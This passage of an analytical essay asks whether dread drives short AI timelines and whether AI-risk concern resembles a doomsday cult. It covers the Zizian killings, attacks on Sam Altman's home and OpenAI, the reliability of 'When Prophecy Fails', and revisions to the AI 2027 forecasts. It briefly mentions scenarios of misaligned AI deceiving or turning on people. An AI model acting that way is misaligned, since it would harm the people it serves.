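People also have motives to believe that everything will be fine. An AI researcher who concludes that the field may kill everyone has to think badly of their career and perhaps give it up. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has said this kind of bias affected him.

The London essayist had seen something similar in late January 2020, when colleagues at the pub agreed that the new virus in China was mostly media hype. The essayist half thought that even a small chance of a pandemic might justify a strong reaction, but didn't say so, and felt a bit reassured. A few weeks later, a housemate who read rationalist forums carried crates of canned food up the stairs while the others rolled their eyes. The colleagues were calm and confident when they misjudged the virus, so dread hadn't distorted their judgement.

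Money can also bias forecasts. One commenter expects powerful interests to keep up the excitement about AGI even if research starts to fail. An executive raising money benefits if investors believe that AGI is close and will be safe, so self-interest can make someone's timeline too short and their estimate of conditional risk too low. Specialists are also a self-selected group, as Sempere argued, so asking whoever seems least emotional is not enough to find an unbiased answer.

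### People who expect AGI soon and feel fine

If dread were behind most short timelines, the people who hold them should usually feel it. Many say they don't. One commenter who found doom before 2030 quite plausible said they naturally drifted towards relaxing, until some announcement from OpenAI made them check whether they had been too optimistic. Another had been working about as hard as they could since 2015, and expected to carry on much the same if their timelines became five years shorter or fifteen years longer. A reader of "Here's the Exit" worried that they weren't frightened enough. When they tried picturing the catastrophe, they felt a calm sadness.

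Some people have plenty of fear but don't attach it to AI. One commenter had lived with an anxiety disorder all their life and wasn't very worried about AI. Another had a serious illness and gave themselves perhaps an even chance of living until 2028, but thought extinction from AI was unlikely. If Valentine's father's theory were right, this person should have been especially likely to expect AI doom.

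These people chose to comment, so their comments don't show how common any of this is. The comments also don't rule out hidden fear, because Valentine thinks people with the old pain often can't notice it in themselves. But if reporting dread confirms the theory and reporting none is taken as a sign of hidden dread, nothing people say about their feelings could count against it. *Consider chilling out in 2028* admits that the theory might be hard to disprove, and says that readers who are confident in their view of AI can sensibly ignore it.

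### How to find out

Valentine proposed testing his theory by looking again in January 2028. Commenters objected that most people with short timelines expect nothing terrible by then, so a normal-looking 2028 would fit both their forecasts and his theory. He conceded that he had made some wrong assumptions and that agreeing on a date was trickier than he had thought. When someone called 2028 a bit early, he answered that it was awfully late if the alarm was wasting people's lives. He also suggested that if fear biases timelines, AGI should keep turning out to be further away than the consensus predicts, but he thought this would be a slow and noisy way to detect the bias. Researchers could detect it faster by scoring forecasts of smaller milestones, with separate results for people who report dread. In the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and experts mostly expected AI milestones too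 late, the opposite of what a general bias towards doom would produce, though this is weak evidence about the most frightened people.

One commenter suggested measuring mood directly, with a standard questionnaire or heart-rate data from a smartwatch. Researchers could see whether people feel worse after they become convinced of the risk, and whether those who take up something like meditation then feel better and believe in the risk less. Valentine liked the idea and offered to help design the study. A stronger version would randomly assign half of a group of worried people to start therapy while the other half waited, and ask everyone for their timeline and conditional risk before and after. If the people in therapy felt better but their estimates didn't change, dread could have only a small role in sustaining those estimates.

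A few people have become calmer and still believed in the danger. The PhD student recovered and kept his belief, as did the 21-year-old who took up meditation and coaching. One reader recognised their former self in "Here's the Exit" and thought its advice would have been tremendously good for them, but still believed that AI might kill everyone. Three cases without a control group can't establish much, and fear may have helped form a belief that then persisted without it. Still, if calming down usually made the danger seem to disappear, we would expect these people to have stopped believing in it.

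It would also help to have forecasters record their mood and their forecasts every month. Researchers could then look at the months when mood and news went in different directions, such as when a forecaster got divorced during a quiet period for AI, or was enjoying a holiday when an alarming new model came out. If the forecast dates moved closer after the divorce and hardly changed after the new model, Valentine would be right about those forecasters.

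Comparing the forecasts of calm and anxious people who are equally knowledgeable about AI is hard, because expecting an early date may have made the anxious people anxious. Researchers would have to measure temperament first, perhaps in students about to start a course on AI, and then compare the forecasts of anxious and calm students who understood the material equally well.

Testing the claim about spreading would take a different experiment, which wouldn't require data about people's childhoods. Researchers could write one forecast in four versions, with AGI arriving in 2030 or 2050 and the result either wonderful or catastrophic, and see which version people pass on. If people shared the two 2030 versions equally often, the close date would be what attracted them. If they preferred catastrophe whatever the date, Valentine would have much better evidence that doom itself helps a forecast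 spread.

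## The view that AI doom has become a doomsday movement

Valentine suspected that frightened people were spreading their fear to one another. Other critics use the harsher word "cult", as Bill Benzon did in the title of his essay "On the Cult of AI Doom". They can mean that the belief has the shape of an apocalypse story, that those who hold it behave like a religious movement, or that particular groups among them control their members' lives. Anyone can check the first claim by comparing texts. The second requires evidence about many ordinary members of the movement, and the third requires court records or testimony from people who were in those groups.

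### The shape of the story

Millenarianism is the belief that the present order will soon end in a total transformation, through ruin, salvation or both. In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) divides millenarian stories into six stages and finds a version of each in talk about AI.

| Stage | Usual form | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | The world is bad and people are discontented | Human bodies and minds are flawed |
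| Prophecy | A warning of a cataclysm or a coming | AI will free us from our mortal bodies |
| Tribulation | Famine, war or collapse | Lost jobs and social upheaval |
| Existential risk | Humanity's survival is at stake | Misaligned superintelligence |
| Intervention | A divine figure or a last-minute discovery | A researcher solves alignment |
| Utopia | A perfect new order | Abundance and digital life |

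Thelot also compares superintelligence to the Antichrist of Christian tradition, since both deceive people by pretending to be good.

The table mixes the beliefs of people who disagree with each other. The prophecy and the utopia come mostly from optimists such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, while Yudkowsky expects a catastrophe that would leave nobody alive to enjoy the new order. Most people who fear AI want to prevent the cataclysm and think they can, whereas Thelot describes it as "not only inevitable but necessary for the arrival of paradise". Their warning is closer to the one in the Book of Jonah, where the people of Nineveh repent and God spares the city. The comparison still has some basis, because many worried people hope for something like the utopia Thelot describes if alignment succeeds.

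Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties", but this doesn't follow. Thelot's example of a secular rescue is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. A real asteroid on course for Earth would produce most of the same stages, including the warning and the heroic scientists, and astronomers would still be right to raise the alarm.

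The record of failed predictions is a better argument. Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, such as a magazine's 1964 announcement that the world had entered an age of famine. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as earlier predicted causes of apocalypse, though it accepts that readers should judge each prediction on its own reasoning.

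That record is a good reason to begin with some scepticism, but it has two weaknesses. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so the list would contain only failures whether the danger was large or small. Some of the predictions also haven't failed, because they were conditional. People said that a nuclear war would destroy civilisation, and no such war has happened. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also a conditional warning.

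Millenarian movements, by definition, expect the end to come soon, so a closer date makes the belief in AI doom fit the definition better. Someone whose timeline moves from 2060 to 2032 looks more like a member of a doomsday movement, even if their other beliefs about AI haven't changed. But people were making this comparison well before the forecasts moved. Thelot cites a scholarly article from 2008 called "Apocalyptic AI".

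### "Cult" as a political word

Calling opponents a cult can be a way to avoid answering them. *No sacred cows*, a column in The Spectator Australia, says that educated people have an "inexhaustible appetite for secular millenarianism" and especially like prophets who blame profit-seeking capitalists. It presents Geoffrey Hinton and others as new prophets of doom who appeared just as interest in climate alarm collapsed. Like the trauma theory, this gives a motive for a belief without showing that the belief is wrong. The motive is also a poor fit for the AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter, most of whom presumably had nothing against profit.

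Critics of the doomers have interests too. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI, opens an essay by saying that people are "freaking out" and that AI "will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it". Such a firm stands to gain if governments think the worriers are irrational, though that doesn't make it wrong.

The word also lets a writer generalize from a tiny group to a very large one. In *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*, an article for a partisan American outlet, Ngo says that a group linked to several killings emerged from the rationalist and effective altruist communities, and lists "AI doomerism" among its beliefs. Other sources support both claims. But those communities have thousands of members, and a reader could easily conclude that the crimes reveal something about all of them.

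### Five signs of control

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Spencer Greenberg guesses that people associate five to ten traits with cults and start calling a group "cult-y" once it has three or four. He thinks the rationalist community obviously has one of these traits, strong shared beliefs that the surrounding society rejects. Many harmless groups also have it, including most small religions and some startups.

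A high-control group governs its members' beliefs, relationships and daily life and makes leaving costly. Five signs bear on that directly:

- People who leave lose their home, income or friends.
- Members have little contact with outsiders.
- Nobody can question the leader.
- The group punishes dissent.
- Its demands on members' time, money or bodies keep growing.

The broad community shows these signs weakly. After mostly leaving, Valentine could still publish long criticisms on LessWrong, where members argued with him at length. Leaving is much harder for someone who works at an AI safety nonprofit, lives with colleagues and dates within the community, because they might lose their job, home and partner at once, even if nobody planned it.

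Yudkowsky is the obvious candidate for the movement's leader. In Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), several interviewees say the Sequences, the Yudkowsky essays that drew the community together, contain the raw material for a cult. According to Brennan, the essays implicitly promise readers that an art of better thinking can solve all their problems and put them among the few people who shape humanity's future. But Brennan, who is a rationalist, also says Yudkowsky shows little interest in running a cult, stays out of community-building and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. Ladish could publicly reject Yudkowsky's "dignity" framing and keep working on the same problem.

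Disagreement about how likely doom is remains common, even in public among people as prominent as Soares, Hubinger and Amodei. A group that required its members to expect doom would be unlikely to allow that. Informal pressure of the kind Sempere described is harder to rule out. Brennan reports that members of out-of-favour groups went to fewer parties because they had to defend their groups there.

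Some members may also defer too much to others' judgement. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher whom Brennan interviewed, said that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". Brennan sees the same habit in effective altruism, where it usually leads to a badly thought-out opinion about charities.

Some people do face real demands, though these come more from the belief than from any organisation. Brennan asks what good it is to be a nurse or a novelist if humanity is about to go extinct. Most people don't have the skills for AI safety research, so someone who accepts the argument can feel useless.

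People outside the community share some of its concern, which counts against the idea that it is only an insiders' doctrine. Hinton, Bengio and Russell all had long careers in AI before they became known for these warnings. But outside support is much stronger for taking the risk seriously than for expecting doom soon. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), from a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI, cites Russell's observation that concern is the consensus among the field's foremost experts. He may be right, but there is no such consensus that doom is near. The typical AI expert in the 2022 tournament thought extinction from AI unlikely even by 2100.

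### Leverage Research and Black Lotus

Brennan spoke to ten people with ties to groups on the edge of the community, and counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs. Some seem to have done no harm, and Brennan does not name those. Apart from the Zizians, the two groups Brennan describes in most detail had little to do with AI from day to day.

Leverage Research was an independent organisation that tried to develop a complete theory of psychology. In one of its techniques, people set a firm intention to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Someone briefly irritated with their partner might announce that they didn't love them and end the relationship. Some researchers came to think that mental processes could pass between minds through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor. But many became convinced that the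 occult was a real way to manipulate the subconscious. Eventually the organisation split into factions that fought each other with occult rituals.

The researchers lived together and mostly dated one another, and Leverage provided meals, transport and help with their post. When people were a poor fit, it moved them to another team rather than letting them go. Teams usually hid their work from one another, so the healthier ones couldn't correct the rest. Brennan's interviewees described teams in which everybody was both victim and perpetrator, rather than blaming a leader. They described a trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session and then couldn't sleep because of her own panic attacks.

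Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival that took some of its ideas from a roleplaying game about magic. Its leader, Brent Dill, supposedly understood the ideas best. If a follower objected to his behaviour, Dill would ask several others to speak to that person. If three of them told him he was wrong, he would send the fourth. He also taught that everyone acts from hidden selfish motives. One former member considered this worse than the coerced drug-taking and the sexual boundary violations, because it took so long to trust people again. Another member cherished parts of the experience. He had spent years in a dead-end job when Dill put him in charge of building the camp, and he discovered that he could manage a dozen people.

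| Sign | Leverage Research | Black Lotus |
|---|---|---|
| Costly to leave | Yes, some felt helpless afterwards | Unclear |
| Isolated | Yes, shared housing and secrecy | Partly, through distrust of outsiders |
| Unquestionable leader | No single one | Mostly |
| Punished dissent | Unclear | Dill steered dissenters to his supporters |
| Escalating demands | Very long psychological sessions | Time, money and sex |

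### The Zizians

The most serious case is a small, loosely connected group around Jack LaSota, who is known as Ziz. Outsiders call its members Zizians, and authorities link them to six deaths. In 2022 one member died during an attack on Curtis Lind, a landlord in Vallejo, California, who had let people from the group camp on his property. Michelle Zajko's parents died of gunshot wounds at their Pennsylvania home on New Year's Eve that year. Lind was later stabbed to death before he could testify about the 2022 attack. In January 2025 border patrol agent David Maland and group member Felix Bauckholt died in a shootout on a Vermont highway.

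These are still mostly allegations. The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported in February 2026 that seven members were in jail in three states and that none of their cases had gone to trial. Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland and could face the death penalty. That June, prosecutors charged Zajko with murdering her parents, as VTDigger reported in *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026). The lead prosecutor admitted that "we don't have a smoking gun" and had difficulty stating a motive. Zajko had earlier denied killing them in a letter from jail quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), and wrote that she and her friends "aren't a murder cult". LaSota has pleaded not guilty to a federal gun charge. Prosecutors had not charged LaSota over any of the deaths as of November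 2026, according to the Romanian report *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* (Moise, 2026).

The Inquirer says that a belief that AI could destroy humanity united the group's members. The Independent lists AI among several shared concerns, along with veganism, animal rights and gender identity. The dead were a landlord, an elderly couple, a border agent and two members of the group. Nothing in the reports connects any of the victims to AI, so fear of AI is a poor explanation for their deaths.

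Brennan blames decision theory, the study of how to choose between actions. The Zizians had their own version, which implied that they should always escalate when threatened. People usually defend such a policy as a deterrent, but it deters only those who know you'll retaliate whatever the consequences. A police officer who has never heard of the policy won't be deterred, so following it during a traffic stop can end in a gunfight.

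Brennan calls this explanation unequivocal, which is too strong. Brennan acknowledges in the same passage that the group has no former members to interview and that any account of its inner workings is speculative. But one detail suggests that ideas mattered. Maximilian Snyder, the man accused of killing Lind, seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading LaSota's blog. If he is guilty, isolation and sleepless nights in a group house can't explain the killing.

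### What the expectation of doom added

Many academics treat a high-control group's beliefs as secondary and attribute its control to threats, lost sleep, isolation and a manipulative leader. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that the beliefs were the core of the problem in their own groups. Their firsthand experience is a reason to listen to them, but people who pride themselves on their reasoning may prefer to think that an idea led them astray.

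Belief in imminent doom seems to have affected people mainly by making the stakes feel higher. One interviewee said that "'something, something dead babies' justifies an awful lot", meaning that a large enough harm can excuse almost any way of preventing it. Another, who knew the Zizians, thought the danger from AI let people see themselves as important and entitled to do strange things. Small events then felt enormous, and a gunfight with the police could feel no more serious than an argument about the dishes.

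Expecting doom also gave people a reason to join and stay. People who thought depression or ADHD was keeping them from helping to save the world would try almost anything to fix it, including ten-hour conversations about their own minds. Brennan thinks many people kept having these conversations because they believed AI was important and couldn't find any other way to help.

The same belief helped Mike Blume a lot. He was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, the first rationalist group house. On tired mornings he told himself that the future of the universe depended on his getting up and learning to program. He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health charities. So belief in the cause, personal trouble and communal living don't always produce a high-control group, even together. Leverage went wrong without one dominant leader. Drugs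 are common in these stories, but Brennan's evidence can't separate their effect from everything else going on.

Brennan's best predictor of whether a group stayed healthy is what its members did all day. Groups stayed healthier when they had goals in the outside world that they could clearly meet or miss. Leverage offers a useful comparison because its teams shared an employer and much of a culture. A team that was launching a cryptocurrency was more functional than teams that spent their days examining one another's minds. However, the more stable people may have chosen the practical projects, so the work might not fully explain the difference.

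There is even less evidence about the effect of a closer date. According to Ngo, LaSota founded the group around a decade ago, years before the forecasts fell in 2022. The first deaths also came that year, but no reporting connects them to a change in anyone's timeline.

### Threats and attacks over AI extinction

Two later cases have a much clearer connection to AI. Around 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told the police that Sam Kirchner was threatening to go to its offices and "murder people". Kirchner, 27, had co-founded the protest group Stop AI. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that he had allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026.

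Before dawn on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of the attack. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and told guards he had come "to burn it down and kill anyone inside". Nobody was hurt. According to KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026), the federal complaint says he was carrying a document about "our impending extinction". Thubron's *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* reports that the document also advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors, and listed names and addresses.

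He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police had also been looking for a possible accomplice, a young woman who phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout.

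Moreno-Gama's writing suggests that his fear was long-standing. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes an essay from earlier that year in which he praised a "Warrior" who is willing to die and to kill for his ideas. KRDO reported that he had also talked with podcast hosts about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs," a reference to the man accused of killing an insurance executive. In December 2025 he wrote on PauseAI's public chat server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." This is the most direct sign in any of these cases that a sense of time running out mattered, though he gave no date. A person can have psychosis and also sincerely fear AI, so the diagnosis wouldn't show that his fear was irrelevant.

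Two days after the firebombing, someone in a passing car appeared to fire a shot at Altman's house. Police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a gun, but Thubron gives no indication that AI motivated them, so this incident shouldn't count as a third case.

### How campaigners and critics responded

PauseAI condemned the attack. It said that Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages over about two years and had never held a role or attended an event, and that a moderator had warned him about one ambiguous message. Stop AI said that he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting after someone said yes. Stop AI had removed Kirchner in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest single funder, called the attack "utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

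Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious people even when nobody calls for violence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that San Francisco's district attorney also asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI. PauseAI, by contrast, argues that frightened people will look for something to do whether or not campaign groups exist, and that without a peaceful movement they would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. In *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, it asks for solutions, "not despair".

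The two cases fit either theory. Both men spent time around campaign groups, as Weiss-Blatt would expect, and both came into conflict with rules against violence or lawbreaking, as PauseAI would expect. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, says she threw Stop AI's founders out of PauseAI because they wanted to break the law in protests. Choosing between the theories would require knowing how many frightened people such groups had calmed down, which crime reports don't show.

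Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warns against treating groups that want regulation like people who want to destroy technology by force. He told Goldman that the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 19th century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns. He would rather people engage with today's groups than dismiss them.

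Murdering the chief executive of an AI company probably wouldn't prevent human extinction, because the company would probably appoint another and its competitors would carry on. The campaigners also think that it would simply be wrong. Someone who expects everyone to die could still tell themselves that one murder is justified. Brennan suggests that rationalists talk more about "ethical injunctions", things that people shouldn't do even if they have a really good argument for doing them. Brennan also suggests that people trust a long, abstract chain of reasoning less when it would justify hurting someone.

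### How many groups, out of how many people

One of Brennan's interviewees thought rationalists might be no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". A murder with an elaborate philosophy behind it attracts far more attention than an ordinary one, so the number of articles about the Zizians is a poor measure of how common such groups are.

The share of the community that belonged to Brennan's half a dozen groups depends on who counts as a member. The community might include only people who live near one another and attend the same events, or it might include every regular reader of LessWrong. If the six groups had 30 people each, their 180 members would make up 3.6% of a community of 5,000 but 0.36% of a community of 50,000. The share in harmful groups would be smaller, since some of the six harmed nobody.

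The same problem affects the killings. Authorities connect the Zizians to four deaths between 2022 and early 2025, not counting the two members who died. The American murder rate in those years was around six per 100,000 people a year, so 10,000 typical Americans would account for about two murders in three years, and 50,000 for about nine. Four is therefore high if there are 10,000 rationalists and low if there are 50,000. It looks worse if rationalists are mostly educated people with steady jobs, who commit fewer murders than average. But all four killings involve a single small group, so they are very weak evidence about anyone outside it.

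A fair comparison would also count similar groups elsewhere. Brennan points out that other Bay Area movements with no interest in AI become obsessed with the inner workings of the mind, but nobody seems to have counted the high-control groups that came out of those movements. *The cult deficit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the investor Peter Thiel's idea that America now has fewer "crazy cults" because fewer people take unorthodox ideas seriously. If he is right, half a dozen strange groups from one community would stand out more now than in 1970. The rationalists' willingness to act on unusual arguments would then help explain both the strange groups and the early attention to AI risk.

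The rate of violence over AI extinction should be measured against everyone who fears it, most of whom have never met a rationalist. If only 1% of American adults seriously expected AI to end humanity, that would be about 2.6 million people, and Kirchner and Moreno-Gama would be fewer than one in a million of them. Companies still have good reason to protect their staff, because one person can kill somebody, but we can't infer much about the rest of the 2.6 million from a rate that low.

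## What happens when the predicted date moves or passes

Some critics compare people who fear AI to a doomsday cult. One possible test of the comparison is how those people respond when a predicted date passes without a disaster. Doomsday believers would be expected to explain it away, while ordinary forecasters would admit the mistake and change their numbers. But the most famous study of failed prophecy is unreliable, so applying this test first requires a closer look at what doomsday groups do when the date passes.

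### The flying saucers that didn't come

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed aliens were sending her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. According to these messages, a great flood would strike North America on 21 December, and flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group along with several paid observers, all pretending to be believers. They published their account, *When Prophecy Fails*, in 1956.

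According to the book, the group had made little effort to recruit anyone before December. No saucer came, and early on the 21st Martin received a new message saying that her followers had spread so much light that God had spared the world. People who had been turning reporters away now called the newspapers. The psychologists thought that people who have given up a great deal for a belief, and have fellow believers around them, can't bear to find out that it is false. In their view, such people keep the belief and look for converts because each convert makes it seem truer. Festinger called the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs cognitive dissonance.

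Kelly went through Festinger's newly unsealed papers for *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025) and concluded that most of this story is untrue. The group was recruiting well before the prophecy failed. In August 1954 Martin's follower Charles Laughead, a doctor, wrote to more than fifty editors and publishers. *When Prophecy Fails* says that apparently none of them printed his letter, but Kelly found it in the September issue of a magazine called *Roundhouse*. Three days before the flood was due, Riecken wrote in his notes that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing".

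The psychologists also interpreted similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who came to sell them cemetery plots. On 18 December, after the saucers had missed their first appointment, Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half. The book treats the salesman's visit as part of a quiet period and the sergeant's as a good example of the group's new energy.

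The belief didn't last either. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no sign of recruiting, and the group soon broke up. Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". She went on channelling messages for decades under the name Sister Thedra, and her followers collected her teachings in 24 volumes. According to Kelly, they contain no defence of the flood prophecy or of the message that cancelled it.

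The researchers had also helped produce the events they described. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead gave a long speech about everything he had sacrificed and said "I can't afford to doubt". Riecken had prompted the speech, which weakens what would otherwise be strong evidence for the theory. When Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone, Martin cheered up and wrote the message saying that the world had been saved.

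Another observer claimed she had dreamed about a flood before she met the group, and Martin took this as independent confirmation. The same observer faked messages from aliens and hindered a psychologist who had come to check on Laughead's children. The researchers and their observers made up about a third of the group, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*.

### What doomsday groups usually do

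Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly's focus on recruiting was rather narrow. Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the saucers failed to arrive, and Gulyas thinks Kelly should have paid more attention to that. He accepts that the study had ethical problems but thinks they weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly believes.

They disagree partly about what counts as a belief surviving. Kelly counts only belief in the flood prophecy and in the message that replaced it. Laughead later suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted", which Kelly treats as backing down. It could just as easily be a way to avoid admitting that the prophecy was wrong, as dissonance theory would predict. Kelly's evidence is therefore much stronger against the claim that failure made the group recruit than against the claim that people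 protect beliefs they have made sacrifices for.

Scholars of religion had long thought that most groups survive a failed prophecy. Melton wrote in 1985 that "within religious groups, prophecy seldom fails", and Dawson's 1999 review agreed that many groups survive. In another 2025 study, Kelly argues that both reviews suffered from survivorship bias, because groups that still exist are much easier to find and study. He says that of Melton's five surviving groups, two had fallen apart immediately, one had lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to another. Dawson's list included a Canadian group that his own source described as defunct.

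Some groups do survive a failed prediction. The Jehovah's Witnesses have outlasted several dates for the end of the world, but Zygmunt in 1970 and Singelenberg in 1989 found that the failures hurt their recruiting. Balch and colleagues followed a Baha'i group in the early 1980s and saw its numbers, conviction and enthusiasm fall. Hardyck and Braden looked for a burst of recruiting in a Pentecostal group in 1962 and didn't find one. These summaries are Kelly's, and he is arguing for a position, but the studies were published decades before his argument.

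Even doomsday groups rarely double down when a prediction fails, so a critic who waits for AI forecasters to do so may never see it. Martin mostly stopped mentioning the flood, and someone who quietly drops a prediction avoids the test just as surely as someone who insists that it came true. It is more useful to ask whether forecasters gave a definite date, said they had been wrong, and changed their forecast because of evidence they described, and whether their forecasts have moved in both directions. Martin gave a date, but afterwards she said that she hadn't really expected the saucers.

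### The date in the title

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best case for examining these questions because its authors have published so many revisions. It tells a detailed story about the next few years of AI, with two endings called "race" and "slowdown". In the version where AI is misaligned, it could turn on people as early as 2030.

*AI 2027* was published on 3 April 2025 with a title that already looked early. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, when AI starts rapidly improving itself, had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The team kept the story in 2027 because he still thought that was the most likely single year, and "because it would be annoying to change". Lifland's median for AGI was 2031.

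The most likely year, or mode, can easily come before the median. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and smaller chances in each later year. Their most likely year is 2027, but their median is 2029, and they think there is a 70% chance that AGI will arrive after 2027. *AI 2027* gained a note explaining this in November 2025, by which time many readers had taken the title as a prediction.

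The story's details were even less certain than its date. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team saw perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AIs would develop the particular aims they have in the scenario, since any exact guess about an AI's aims will probably be wrong. A scenario this specific was bound to be wrong somewhere, so it makes more sense to judge the team by its forecasts than by the plot.

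### Later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists both men's medians up to January 2026. The table shows when each expected AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row subtracts a year and a half, which is how far they said their medians moved in April 2026.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
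|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The AI Futures Project gave most of the explanation for the later dates in December 2025, in *AI Futures Model* (2025). It had rebuilt the calculation behind its forecasts, and with Lifland's central assumptions the date for a "superhuman coder" moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before then. In the old model, the project had unknowingly assumed that improvements to AI software never get harder to find, and a bug had overstated how much early AI would help researchers. Three other factors added about a year each: revised estimates of other quantities,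 slower growth in computing power and staff, and the computing power that experiments use up.

The project admitted that these corrections had changed its views more than any new evidence about AI had. The elaborate model published with *AI 2027* had therefore been giving dates that were too early for reasons unrelated to AI. Lifland had suspected something like this, and in April 2025 his own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, while the model's was December 2028.

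Newspapers made the change look bigger than it was. The AI Futures Project complained that several had compared its old most likely year with its new median, though it conceded it hadn't displayed the old medians very prominently. The Guardian said in its headline that an expert had delayed the "possible destruction of humanity". But the update was mainly about when AI would be able to do all of an AI company's programming, and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* pointed out that it didn't try to predict whether or when AI might destroy humanity.

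Four months later the dates moved closer again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) focused on the arrival of an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's newest measurements suggested that the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every four months, rather than the five and a half the project had assumed. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, was also earning more than $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release.

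Some of the change came from judgement. Kokotajlo had thought that an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he reduced this to one year. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, going from one-year to three-year tasks takes a little over six months, so lowering the requirement could by itself explain more than a third of the change in his date. He was open about lowering it, but his impression of a new model is much harder for others to check than a measurement.

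### Three ways to reach the same year

By August 2026 the team had added two more ways to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that both gave dates similar to those from the method based on METR's tasks. Their timelines shortened slightly, and they felt somewhat more confident in them.

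The method based on programmers' speed starts from Kokotajlo's guess that AI made programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1. He thought the Automated Coder would correspond to programmers working 20 times as fast as without AI, a gain of 19, and that the gain was doubling every five months. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in the spring of 2028.

The weak point in Kokotajlo's forecast is its starting figure, which assumes that AI makes programmers twice as fast. A METR study had found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. With everything else unchanged, starting from 1.2 would move the date to the spring of 2029, and starting from 1.04 would move it to the spring of 2030. Kokotajlo based his figure partly on a survey in which Anthropic's staff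 estimated their own speedup at about four times, but nobody has measured the true figure well.

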